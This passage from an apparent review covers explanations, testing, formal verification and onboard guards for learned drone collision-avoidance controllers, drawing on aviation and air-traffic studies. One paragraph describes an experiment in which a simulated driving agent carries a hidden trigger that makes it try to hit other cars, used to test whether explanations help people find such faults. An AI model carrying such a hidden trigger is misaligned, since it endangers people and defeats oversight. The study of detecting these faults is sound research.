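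A pilot who has 0.7 seconds to intervene can't use a heat map. Faster computers wouldn't help much, because the pilot would still have to look at the map and compare it with the scene.

Flying more slowly gives the pilot more time, though perhaps less than one would expect. At 3 m/s, the drone in this example could stop in 0.9 m, so a pilot who saw the tree from 20 m away would have about six seconds before having to brake. But the pilot can't read the reason for a turn until the network commands it. If that happens 8 m from the tree, the pilot has only about two seconds.

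A supervisor can have more time to read an explanation when a drone is avoiding another aircraft. Two drones that fly straight at each other at 15 m/s each, and exchange positions by radio from 1 km away, have 33 seconds before they meet. In that time, a supervisor could read a sentence and check it against a map.

For obstacles at close range, this leaves three uses for explanations: training before the flight, very short alerts during it, and review after an incident.

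### Alerts during a flight

*Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2021) studied how well people follow several drones that give explanations at the same time. Participants watched roughly 90-second recordings of simulated search missions. When a drone changed its behaviour, the screen showed why, for example that it was flying lower and slower because of mist. The drones followed programmed rules, not a learned policy. Seventy-eight crowd workers with no drone experience each watched one of five recordings, and seven people with drone experience watched all five.

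In two of the recordings, two drones reported events at the same time, and one of the reports was false. With brief explanations next to each drone on the map, 64% of the crowd workers understood what both drones were doing, compared with 48% with detailed explanations. Only about 16 people watched each recording, so the difference amounts to two or three people. The comments support the difference, however, since the most frequent complaint was that things happened too fast.

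The participants were poor at noticing errors. In one recording, a drone mistook an object for a person and started to follow it, and five of the seven experts believed it. Crowd workers who watched this recording got 23% of the situation right, on average, compared with 62.5% for a recording in which a single drone correctly reported mist. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations worsened people's bias towards the automation, but their study can't establish this because every participant saw explanations, and people might have missed the same errors without them. It does show that people can miss an error even when they have both an explanation and live video. Over 80% of the crowd workers checked a drone's video, or wanted to, when it alone reported an event, but only about 20% checked both videos when two drones did.

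The most effective alert indicated that the operator needed to act. After a mechanical failure, one drone's status changed to "Needs Human Control" and an icon blinked. Six of the seven experts noticed and said they would have taken over. This is encouraging for short alerts, but an avoidance policy that fails to detect a wire would not register a failure, so another component would have to trigger the alert.

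An alert also helps only if someone is paying attention. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* studied mind wandering rather than explanations, but its task was much closer to the one here. People supervised an autopilot that steered a drone round obstacles, acknowledged each manoeuvre, and ordered an emergency descent if they saw a collision warning. The autopilot chose the wrong side in 40% of trials in one condition and 7% in the other. People's minds wandered regardless of how reliable the autopilot was, and this affected their engagement with the task. Someone supervising twenty drones that almost never make a mistake would have even less to keep them engaged.

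### How F-16 pilots came to trust an automatic pull-up

The best field evidence about trust in automatic avoidance comes from crewed fighters. *AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Lachance, 2015) describes the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS), which the US Air Force began fitting to its F-16s in September 2014. When the system detects that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, it takes control, pulls up and hands control back. Auto-GCAS does not use machine learning. Its users are on board, so their own lives depend on it, and they can switch it off.

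Auto-GCAS gives pilots something close to an explanation. Two arrows on the head-up display move toward each other as the aircraft approaches the point where the system will take over. The arrows warn the pilot of the takeover without giving the reason for it.

Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, interviewed 15 test pilots, who cared most that the system didn't interfere when nothing was wrong. To achieve this, its developers had asked pilots to fly at terrain and pull up at the last moment they found comfortable, then designed the system to wait until after that moment. The test pilots also liked the manoeuvre, a pull-up with the wings level, because they had trained to do it. The arrows helped them anticipate it, but Lyons and colleagues warned that pilots could also use the arrows to fly closer to the ground. Ho, Sadler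 and colleagues (2017), in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, interviewed operational pilots and likewise found that the arrows might change how they flew.

That study covered the first of three years of fieldwork. Lyons (2021), in *Trust Research in AFRL*, summarises all three:

| Year | Pilots surveyed | Pilots interviewed | Trust | Activation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
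| 1 | 142 | 168 | Highly variable, "moderate at best" | About 10% |
| 2 | 100 | 131 | Moderate to high | About 20% |
| 3 | 77 | 103 | "Very high and universal" | About 34% |

(The activation rate is presumably the share of pilots who had experienced an automatic pull-up.)

In the first year, pilots knew little about the system, early errors caused uncertainty, and some units flew with it switched off. Pilots then came to trust it more as they heard about colleagues it had saved. A video of it saving a student pilot became "kind of legendary". Instructors added the system to the training course, and pilots could trigger a similar recovery to learn how it felt. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots. Lockheed Martin, which makes the system, reports 13 in *Auto GCAS*.

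Performance seems to have mattered most, followed by familiarity. It's impossible to say how much the arrows contributed, because everything changed at once and there was no comparison group. The surveys and interviews also recorded only what pilots said about the system and didn't measure how they acted when it was wrong.

Pilots might take longer to trust a learned controller. In *An Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Reinforcement Learning*, Sevgili, Cilan and colleagues (2026) trained a network to avoid ground collisions in a jet trainer. Experts from the manufacturer reviewed its behaviour in simulation, but the study didn't examine pilots' trust. The network moves the control surfaces directly, so its escape manoeuvre can vary with the terrain, whereas the F-16's system always performs the pull-up its pilots know. A drone that passes similar trees on different sides would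 be hard to anticipate for the same reason. The paper also cites a study that found similar levels of trust among novice and experienced F-16 pilots, but a risk of complacency among the novices.

### Controllers with minutes to spare

Air traffic controllers often have minutes to consider a conflict, so they can use explanations that would be far too slow for a drone pilot near a tree. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes sessions in which controllers watched and commented as two software agents, Hawk and Falcon, managed a simulated sector. The display showed which aircraft each agent treated as relevant.

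One of Hawk's choices involved a faster aircraft closing on a slower one at 12 knots. The controllers considered this "basically nothing", with good reason, since making up 5 nautical miles at that rate takes 25 minutes. They concluded that Hawk was too cautious about such cases. Seeing which aircraft Hawk had considered let them identify this flaw, and being able to identify flaws is a large part of warranted trust. But the evidence consists of comments on particular cases, so it doesn't establish how many of an agent's mistakes controllers would catch during a shift.

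A more controlled experiment was less favourable to explanations. *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control* describes two simulations, with 20 and 16 controllers, in which some of the advice came from deep reinforcement learning that started from human demonstrations. The controllers saw the advice as a simple line, a more detailed diagram, or a diagram with text. Overall, the amount of explanation didn't affect how they responded, though it could still have mattered in particular situations. Their responses depended instead on whether the advice kept aircraft as far apart as they liked to keep them. That is a doubtful basis for trust, because advice that resembles a controller's own habits may share the controller's mistakes.

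Other papers on air traffic control make arguments about explanations but don't test them on people. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* presents charts of input importance as a way to increase trust. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes a display that lets controllers replay an agent's decisions step by step. It recommends the display for training and review, but argues that so much detail would burden controllers in routine work.

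The Alan Turing Institute's case study, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, presents a scenario for discussion, based on a trial that hasn't taken place. A learned agent recommends instructions, and a controller accepts, changes or rejects them. The case study warns that people who supervise good automation drift into passive monitoring, even when they formally make every decision. Explanations might keep controllers engaged, but reading them also takes attention away from the traffic. The case study suggests measuring controllers' response times with and without explanations to find out which effect is stronger.

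The case study also considers showing controllers the critic network's forecast of future reward as a sign of the agent's confidence. It cautions that a low forecast indicates only lower expected reward. On a drone, the forecast might fall at the edge of a wood only because the flight will take longer, and a pilot who read this as danger would intervene unnecessarily.

### Learning to predict a policy before flight

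Trainees have time to study explanations properly before a flight. If the explanations work, trainees should be able to predict what the drone will do and recognise when it will fail. Several experiments have tested something similar with simulated learned agents, though not with drone pilots.

In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), people saw a map of a search-and-rescue mission with four agents and answered questions about what the agents would do. They answered more questions correctly with the paper's new explanations than with a baseline explanation. This is good evidence that some explanations are better than others for anticipating behaviour, but it doesn't show how either kind compares with watching the agents for a while.

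In other experiments, a misleading explanation could score well. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) tested explanations that a language model wrote of two simulated rescue agents, a medic and an engineer. Participants judged whether each explanation was reasonable and helpful, and said what the agent would do next "according to the explanation". They could answer that last question perfectly even if the explanation was false. Some of the explanations based on decision-tree copies of the agents may well have been false, because the copies matched between 83% and 100% of the agents' choices.

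Some studies measured trust without separating warranted from unwarranted trust. *xSRL* (2024) showed 270 people, in nine groups of 30, videos of a navigation agent succeeding and failing, and asked about their understanding and trust. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) randomly divided 70 people into 37 who received explanations and 33 who didn't, and asked them to find out why an agent had failed. This is a useful test, but the researchers also hypothesised that explanations would raise trust in the agent, and it isn't obvious that people should trust an agent more after studying its failures.

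The task in *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) comes closest to what a drone course needs. Participants with some knowledge of computing used explanations to find what triggered a hidden fault built into a simulated driving agent. In a particular arrangement of cars and lanes, the agent switched to a second policy and tried to hit other cars.

A drone trainer could copy this design by preparing a policy that ignores obstacles less than 5 cm wide, then giving explanations to half of the trainees. If 30% of trainees found the fault without explanations and 50% found it with them, the trainer would need about 90 people per group for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. That is several times the size of the groups in most of these studies.

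None of the main studies of explained drone controllers tested its explanations on users, so the claim that such explanations help non-experts is still untested for learned collision avoidance. He, Aouf and Song intended their sentences and heat maps for end users, but they tested how the drone flew, not whether users understood the explanations. Thomas and colleagues called their attention controller interpretable but didn't test whether people could interpret it.

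### Asking a chatbot after an incident

The most informative experiment on over-reliance concerns cyberattacks on drones. In *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026) asked 57 people with some experience of AI to review 20 alerts from a system that detects intrusions into drone networks. It was a conventional classifier, not a policy trained by reinforcement learning, and it was wrong about six of the alerts.

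A third of the participants saw only the system's verdict. Another third also had a dashboard with SHAP scores, counterfactual explanations and other tools. The rest could ask a language model, which used the same tools and answered in ordinary sentences. The researchers recorded participants' judgements before and after they used the interface.

| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
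| Agreed with the system | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Adopted the system's verdict when it was right and they had been wrong | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Kept their own judgement when it was right and the system was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Correct final decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |

Both kinds of explanation improved accuracy, but someone who agreed with every verdict would have been right 14 times out of 20, or 70%. People with the language model scored almost exactly that, and people with the dashboard scored only slightly higher. Most of the improvement could therefore have come from deferring to the system more often rather than distinguishing its good verdicts from its bad ones.

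The most worrying result is in the third row of the table. With the language model, people who had been right gave way to a wrong verdict almost nine times out of ten. Questionnaires would not have revealed this, because average trust was nearly the same for the language model (4.23) and the dashboard (4.20), and people rated the language model as more useful.

Each group had about 19 people, and Nguyen and colleagues didn't separately test the difference between the language model and the dashboard. Their test statistics for reliance also look too large for groups this small with such varied results, so the averages are a better guide than the significance levels. Still, self-reliance fell a lot with both interfaces, and accident investigators should take the warning seriously. An investigator who asks a chatbot why a drone hit a tree will get a fluent answer and may stop looking at the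 log.

### When a true reason misleads

An explanation can encourage misplaced trust even if it is faithful. Suppose fog produces false readings in the depth camera, and the drone turns left to avoid an obstacle that isn't there. The explanation "Turning left, obstacle ahead" correctly describes what the network responded to. A pilot who takes it as confirmation will trust the drone more because of its mistake. If the pilot instead checks the explanation against the video and sees nothing ahead, they will realise that the camera is misreading the fog.

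The second pilot and the controllers who worked out that Hawk was too cautious are evidence that explanations help, but the five drone experts who believed in a person who wasn't there are a reason for doubt. The results may depend on what people could check and whether they had time. The controllers could compare Hawk's choice of aircraft with their own, and pilots could soon confirm what the F-16's arrows showed. Readers of a fluent paragraph about a cyberattack have much less to compare it with.

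This favours showing a drone pilot what the policy is about to do and what it is responding to. The display could draw the next two seconds of the path over the live video and outline the obstacles that affect the policy's commands. If a wire was visible in the video but had no outline, the pilot could see that the policy wasn't responding to it, without reading anything. But the outlines would have to come from the policy's own responses, because a separate object detector might outline a wire that the policy ignores.

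Nguyen and colleagues suggest having software make operators match the system's claim to a specific pattern in the data before they confirm it. An investigator has time for that after an incident, but a pilot with 0.7 seconds doesn't. Pilots are better off learning during their own training which obstacles the drone tends to miss, so that they can slow it down or take over before it reaches one.

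## What can testing, proof and onboard guards show that explanations cannot?

A faithful explanation of why a drone turned left is evidence about that one command, but operators and authorities mostly need evidence about collisions. Testing, proof and onboard guards provide it more directly.

| Evidence | A claim it can support | What the claim depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Test flights | The drone fails on fewer than 1 flight in 1,000 | Later flights resembling the tested ones |
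| Formal proof | The network never commands a right turn for any input in a stated range | Someone having stated the right range and the right property |
| Onboard guard | The risk of collision stays below a limit, whatever the network commands | The guard's sensors and its model of the surroundings |
| Explanation | The network turned because of the trunk | Faithfulness |

### How much 50 flights can show

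He and colleagues' drone reached its goal in 46 of 50 simulated flights and four of five real ones. With so few flights, the true success rate could be well above or below the observed one. A 95% confidence interval gives a plausible range, using a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated experiments. Wilson's formula works reasonably well for small samples:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

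Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of flights, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

| Flights | Successes | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 46 of 50 | 92% | 81% to 97% |
| Real | 4 of 5 | 80% | 38% to 96% |

The real drone might therefore fail on anywhere from 4% to 62% of such flights. The intervals overlap so much that nobody can tell from these flights whether the controller performs worse on the real drone than in the simulator.

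A perfect record leaves room for failure too. If the drone fails on a share f of flights, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record. Dutta and colleagues' drone completed all 24 of its main trials, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 12%. To bring the limit down to 1 in 1,000, a team needs

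n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

flights without a single failure. One failure raises the number to about 4,740. And 1 in 1,000 is a modest target, since a delivery drone that makes 20 flights a day would still fail about every 50 days.

At 35 seconds each, 3,000 flights take only 29 hours in the air. Making them independent is harder, because 3,000 flights past the same tree on the same calm morning mostly repeat one test. If the team retrains the network after a failure, strictly speaking the count starts again, because the retrained network is a new one.

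### When the conditions change

These figures hold only for flights drawn from the same mix of conditions as the tests. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from crewed aviation. Its hypothetical system keeps an aircraft on the centre line after landing, using a network that estimates the aircraft's position and heading from a camera image. A version trained on simulated morning images had a squared error of 2.3 on new morning images and 103.4 at night, and testing it on more morning images would not have revealed the problem.

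Random tests can also miss a weakness in conditions they cover, because the situations that matter are rare. In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated wheeled vehicle by reinforcement learning to reach a goal past an obstacle and several unsafe zones. They tested it from random starting points, then from points 0.2 to 0.3 m from the obstacle.

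| | Requirement | Random starts (500 runs) | Starts near the obstacle (250 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | At least 60% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average time in unsafe zones | At most 20 steps | 15.5 steps | 23.5 steps |
| Hit the obstacle | At most 10% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

Imrie and colleagues conclude that the vehicle fails two of its three requirements when it starts near the obstacle. The evidence is fairly convincing for the time spent in unsafe zones, but not for reaching the goal. The vehicle reached the goal in 57.6% of missions, with an interval from 51% to 64% that includes the required rate. The pass at 60.8% is just as doubtful, because its interval of 56% to 65% also includes that rate. The requirement on unsafe zones also limits the time on any single mission, and an average of 15.5 steps is compatible with many missions of more than 20.

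### Proof for every input in a range

Tests cover only the inputs tried. In formal verification, a program proves a statement about every input in a range, including the infinitely many between any two tested inputs.

Suppose a network's turn command, in degrees per second, is 4 × max(0, 10 − d), where d is the distance to a tree in metres. If d is between 4 and 6, then 10 − d is also between 4 and 6, so the command is between 16 and 24. This proves, without running the network, that the command is at least 15 degrees per second at every distance in that range.

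Many networks consist of units like max(0, x), which either pass their input on or output zero. For distances from 8 to 12 m, the unit above passes its input on over part of the range and outputs zero over the rest, so the program has to split the problem into two cases. Each case is linear, so standard methods can solve it. But a network with 300 such units could need 2³⁰⁰ cases, a number with 91 digits. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced an algorithm that splits a unit into two cases only when it has to. After it had split about a tenth of the units, the narrower ranges often determined which case applied to each of the others.

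The method was tested on 45 networks built for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system's precomputed table of advisories takes up more than 2 GB, and engineers trained the networks to reproduce it in less than 3 MB. Because these networks copy a table and did not learn by reinforcement learning, they are easier to check than a learned avoidance policy. The table provides a right answer to compare with each network's output.

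Each network has 300 units and five inputs: the distance and direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The two remaining quantities, the previous advisory and the time until vertical separation is lost, determine which of the 45 networks to use. The network scores the five possible advisories, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score.

One property is that the network advises a strong right turn when an intruder is near and approaching from the left. A program needs this in numbers:

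- distance from 250 to 400 feet
- direction from 0.2 to 0.4 radians (11 to 23 degrees) to the left of the nose
- heading within 0.005 radians (0.3 degrees) of exactly opposite
- own speed from 100 to 400 feet per second, and the intruder's from 0 to 400

Reluplex took about five and a half hours to prove the property for the one network tested. The proof covers every combination of values in these ranges but none outside them, so it doesn't apply if the intruder's heading is one degree away from exactly opposite.

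| Property | Networks checked | Proved | Counterexample found | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | 41 | 0 | 4 |
| Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advisory | 36 | 1 | 35 | 0 |
| Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| Slower intruder straight ahead and moving away: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 |
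| Six properties, each for a single network | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The 35 counterexamples turned out to be acceptable because the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advisory, so the fault was in the property. The counterexample among the single-network properties was a real error, an input for which the network's output did not match the table. Simulations had shown the same discrepancy, and the researchers planned to retrain the network.

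Proof can also settle questions that attribution scores can't, such as whether a drone always turns harder when a tree is closer. Answering that requires comparing two runs of the same network. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the format researchers use to state such problems couldn't express these comparisons until 2026.

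The programs have become much faster. In the 2026 competition, organisers allowed six hours for 186 checks on the ACAS Xu networks, or just under two minutes each on average. In 2017, the average time for a property ranged from about five minutes to 50 hours per network. α,β-CROWN, which computes bounds on graphics processors and splits cases where the bounds are too loose, placed first among the 13 entries. Developers built the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with an AI coding agent.

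A verifier can make mistakes, for instance through rounding errors. The organisers deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and award 10 for a right one, and they check every claimed counterexample by running the network on it. An authority that relied on a verifier's proofs would presumably want at least that much scrutiny.

### From one command to a whole flight

Each ACAS Xu property concerns a single advisory. Katz, Barrett and colleagues left it to later work to determine whether an aircraft that follows the advisories avoids a collision.

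CORA and NNV, two of the tools in the 2026 competition, can also analyse a network together with the vehicle it controls, although the competition doesn't test this. They start with a set of possible positions and speeds. They compute a set that contains every command the network could give, then a set that contains every position the drone could reach, and repeat. If none of the position sets touches an obstacle, the whole flight is safe.

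The sets are usually a little too large, and the excess accumulates. Suppose each cycle makes them 3% wider. At 12 cycles a second, an initial uncertainty of 10 cm grows to about 3.5 m after ten seconds, which is wider than many gaps between trees. The tool then can't prove that the flight is safe, even if it is.

In another approach, engineers look for a quantity, comparable to energy, that falls with every command until the vehicle settles where it should. If a program proves that every step lowers this quantity, the proof covers the whole flight without following it step by step. The competition's two sets of problems on such certificates for controllers contain networks with two to six inputs, while the network on Dutta and colleagues' drone has 20,743.

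### Why depth images are harder

Stating what to prove is a larger problem than the number of inputs, since the 2026 competition includes an image classifier with 138 million parameters and about 150,000 inputs. "An intruder between 250 and 400 feet away" is a range of one input, but "a tree between 4 and 6 m away" is a complicated set of depth images, because the trunk can have any width, lean or position. Nobody can write that set as a range for each pixel. If every pixel may vary freely between 4 and 20 m, nearly all the resulting images are noise that no camera would produce.

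Researchers therefore often prove the weaker claim that small changes to one particular image don't alter the network's output. For a drone, this would show that a little sensor noise in that image wouldn't change a left turn into a right turn. The proof wouldn't cover the image the drone would see if the same tree were half a metre further away.

One way round this is to add a second network that generates the camera images. One set of problems in the competition joins a network that generates images of a vehicle at a chosen distance to the network that receives them. The combined network has five inputs, the distance and four numbers describing the rest of the scene, so "between 4 and 6 m" can again be written as a range on an input. The proof covers only images the generator can produce, so testing is still needed to check whether they include every real tree.

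Engineers can also make a network easier to verify by shrinking its input images. The runway network that Paul and colleagues use takes images reduced from 128 by 256 pixels to 8 by 16, because its creators wanted to analyse it with a verification program. Images that coarse may be enough to locate a runway's centre line, but on a drone they could easily lose a thin branch.

### One cycle with an onboard guard

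An onboard guard checks each command in flight, so nobody has to prove anything about the network. The guard described by Rieder and colleagues relies on a model of the surroundings, which gives the probability of each possible next state after each action. From this model, a program computes the risk of every action in advance:

risk(s, a, h) = Σ P(s, a, s′) × risk(s′, h − 1)

Here s is the current state, a is the action, s′ is a possible next state, and P is the probability of reaching it. The last term is the chance of a collision within the remaining h − 1 steps if the drone behaves as safely as possible from then on.

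Take a drone that flies at 3 m/s towards a trunk and, to keep things simple, can only fly on or brake. It covers 0.25 m per cycle. Braking takes 0.9 m in calm air and 1.1 m if a gust strikes, which has a 10% chance. The guard tolerates a risk of 1%. When the drone is 1.3 m from the trunk, one cycle goes like this:

1. The policy receives the depth image and commands the drone to fly on.
2. The guard receives the drone's speed and its distance to the trunk.
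3. It looks up the risk of flying on. The drone would be 1.05 m from the trunk at the next cycle, where even braking has a 10% chance of ending in a collision. The risk is therefore 10%.
4. It looks up the risk of braking now, which is zero because 1.1 m is always enough.
5. It blocks the policy's command, and the drone brakes.

If every action is too risky, the guard needs a fallback, such as braking or landing. The guard works the same way whether the network is well trained, badly trained or incomprehensible, which is why guards appeal to authorities that can't inspect how the network makes decisions.

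However, the guarantee depends on the model. Engineers have to know how far the drone travels while braking, how often gusts occur and how obstacles move. The usual method also requires a finite list of states and actions, so they have to divide continuous distances and speeds into steps. They keep the list manageable by modelling only what matters for safety.

A guard also affects performance. In *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control*, Beirami and Islam (2026) trained a policy to hold a simulated F-16 at a set airspeed by controlling its throttle. The task did not involve avoiding collisions. Their guard predicts the next few airspeeds, adds a margin based on earlier prediction errors, and overrides the throttle if the aircraft might leave the permitted band. Under strong disturbances and a stricter speed limit, the policy met its requirement in 60% of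 20 runs by itself and in 95% with the guard. The confidence intervals are 39% to 78% and 76% to 99%, so the guard probably helped, but 20 runs are too few to show by how much. In ordinary conditions, the guard increased the time to settle at a new speed from 2.3 to 6.3 seconds.

The margin was also less conservative than "guarantee" implies. Beirami and Islam set it to cover 70% of single-step prediction errors and measured those errors in ordinary conditions.

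### When the guard's information is wrong

Suppose the depth camera misses a wire in the drone's path. The policy keeps the drone on course, and a guard that uses the same camera doesn't stop it. The drone hits the wire even though both components work as designed. Fog can cause the opposite error, making the guard repeatedly stop the drone for obstacles that don't exist.

Engineers can give the guard its own sensor. If the camera misses one wire in 100, a small radar misses one in 20, and their failures are independent, the two together miss only one wire in 2,000. The failures may not be independent, since the thinnest wires are probably hard for both sensors to detect.

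Engineers can also allow for known errors. If the measured distance may be 0.3 m too long, the guard should treat 1.3 m as 1.0 m and intervene earlier. This works for errors of centimetres. But with the satellite-navigation errors of up to 60 m that Zongo and Wei model, a guard that always allowed for the largest error would leave little room for drones that are supposed to stay 100 m apart. The guard can also treat a missing camera reading as an obstacle, but only if engineers have planned for that case.

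### Where explanations help

An explanation can help a team discover that a network scores well by relying on the wrong cue. For example, if every tree in a simulator stands on bare, flat ground, the network might learn to respond to the base of the trunk, and the drone might complete 3,000 simulated flights without a collision. In a real forest, bushes would hide that cue on some trees. More flights in the same simulator would never reveal the problem, but a heat map that was always bright at the base of the trunk might lead someone to add bushes to the simulator.

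The new test would then show whether the heat map was right. If it was misleading, the team has lost only an afternoon. Failing to show a cue that the controller relies on is a more serious error, because a team that sees nothing odd in its heat maps may stop looking. Testing can also find such cues without a heat map, as when Zhuang and colleagues found that a controller depended on the shape of obstacles.

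Explanations of a different kind can help choose test cases. Pranger, Chockler and colleagues (2024), in *Test Where Decisions Matter*, rank states by how much the choice of action affects safety. For each action, they compute the best chance of staying safe afterwards. The importance of a state is the difference between its best and worst actions. For the drone that can only fly on or brake:

| Distance to the trunk | Best chance of avoiding it after flying on | Best chance after braking | Importance |
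|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 1.3 m | 90% | 100% | 0.1 |
| 1.0 m | 0% | 90% | 0.9 |
| 0.8 m | 0% | 0% | 0 |

A state's importance is highest just before it is too late, and falls to zero once no action can help. The method checks which actions the policy chooses in the most important states, fixes those choices in the model, and calculates two estimates of safety for every state. One assumes that the policy acts as safely as possible in all unchecked states, and the other that it acts as dangerously as possible. If even the pessimistic estimate is acceptable, the policy is safe from that state, whatever it does in the unchecked ones. The method repeats these steps until the two estimates nearly agree.

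In a small grid world with 196 states, 33 queries to a learned policy were enough to classify every state as safe or unsafe. Randomly chosen queries had to cover almost every state. The researchers also tested policies for a simulated drone flying between buildings in wind, a setting with 25,517 states. These policies came from a conventional control method designed for safety, not from deep reinforcement learning. In the two strongest winds, the tests still found 15 and 775 states from which the policy was unsafe although safe flight was possible. At one wind level, ranking the states cut the time for a full check from about 30 minutes to 4.5 minutes.

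Highlighting important decisions is a standard technique in explainable AI, and it saves a lot of work here. But the ranking comes from the model of the surroundings, so it shows where a decision matters but not why the network made it. The technique also requires a model with a manageable number of states, which nobody has for raw depth images. A team could still build such a model from the drone's distance, speed and heading, then render a depth image for each important state.

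After an accident, explanations become useful fairly late in the investigation. Suppose a drone with a guard has hit a tree. Investigators would first compare the logged distance with the real one. If the camera reported 4 m when the trunk was 1 m away, the fault lies in the sensing, and how the network chose its command hardly matters. If the distance was right and the guard allowed the command, the guard's model was wrong. That doesn't explain why the policy was flying at the tree, but an attribution can help investigators choose what to change in a replay. It may also help them work out which other situations would trigger the same fault.

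### Building a safety argument

Authorities rarely rely on one kind of evidence. Developers combine several kinds in a safety case, which *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) defines as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The guidance divides this work into six stages: scope, requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment.

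Imrie and colleagues adapted AMLAS to reinforcement learning as AMLAS-RL, using the wheeled vehicle as their example. Reinforcement learning has no fixed dataset to review, so the data stage instead produces three plans, for training, for the developers' own tests and for independent verification. The developers don't see the verification plan. This separation was useful because the vehicle had passed 1,000 of the developers' random tests before the verifiers exposed the weakness by starting it near the obstacle.

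The verifiers also built a simplified probabilistic model from 5,000 runs and checked the requirements on it. The results (60.4% reaching the goal, 17.5 steps in unsafe zones and 5.8% collisions) were similar to those of the random tests and did not reveal the problem near the obstacle. The published formulas swap the labels for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, so, read literally, they require a collision on at least 60% of missions. The reported figures are clearly based on the intended meaning, but mislabelling a requirement in this way could make a correct proof worthless.

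Imrie and colleagues mention explainability in their introduction as an active area of research but give it no role in the six stages. It would fit most naturally into the last stage, where developers keep a log of erroneous behaviour. Imrie and colleagues propose using the log to find the state and action that immediately led to a crash, then perhaps adding a guard. They note that the analysis may have to cover a longer sequence of states and actions.

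Paul and colleagues deal with a more dangerous case. The Federal Aviation Administration published their report in July 2026, but it doesn't represent the agency's policy. They assume that a failure of the runway system would be catastrophic, which puts it at level A, and they organise the argument around three properties:

- **Intent.** The requirements describe what the people who need the system want.
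- **Correctness.** The system meets those requirements in foreseeable conditions.
- **Innocuity.** Anything in the system that the requirements don't call for has no unacceptable effect.

One design uses three cameras, each with its own network and a filter that rejects unusual images, because a network will sometimes be wrong about an ordinary image and nothing inside it can detect this. If the three results all disagree for ten cycles in a row, the flight management system has to announce a failure. This guards against one bad network or a dirty lens, but it is weaker against an error that all three networks share. Even the version trained on images from all conditions had a squared error of 15.7 at night, compared with 2.7 to 3.7 in daylight, so three copies of it could agree on the wrong position.

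Paul and colleagues leave open in their conclusion whether the arguments can include "some degree of design explainability". Innocuity seems the most likely place for it. Because nobody can trace the parts of a network to requirements, Paul and colleagues list the ways the network could fail and require a safeguard for each, though they admit that such a list is hard to prove complete. An explanation could add items to the list. For example, if a heat map suggests that a drone responds to the foot of a tree trunk, engineers could list a hidden trunk base as a possible cause of failure, test whether it is one, and require the guard to cover it.
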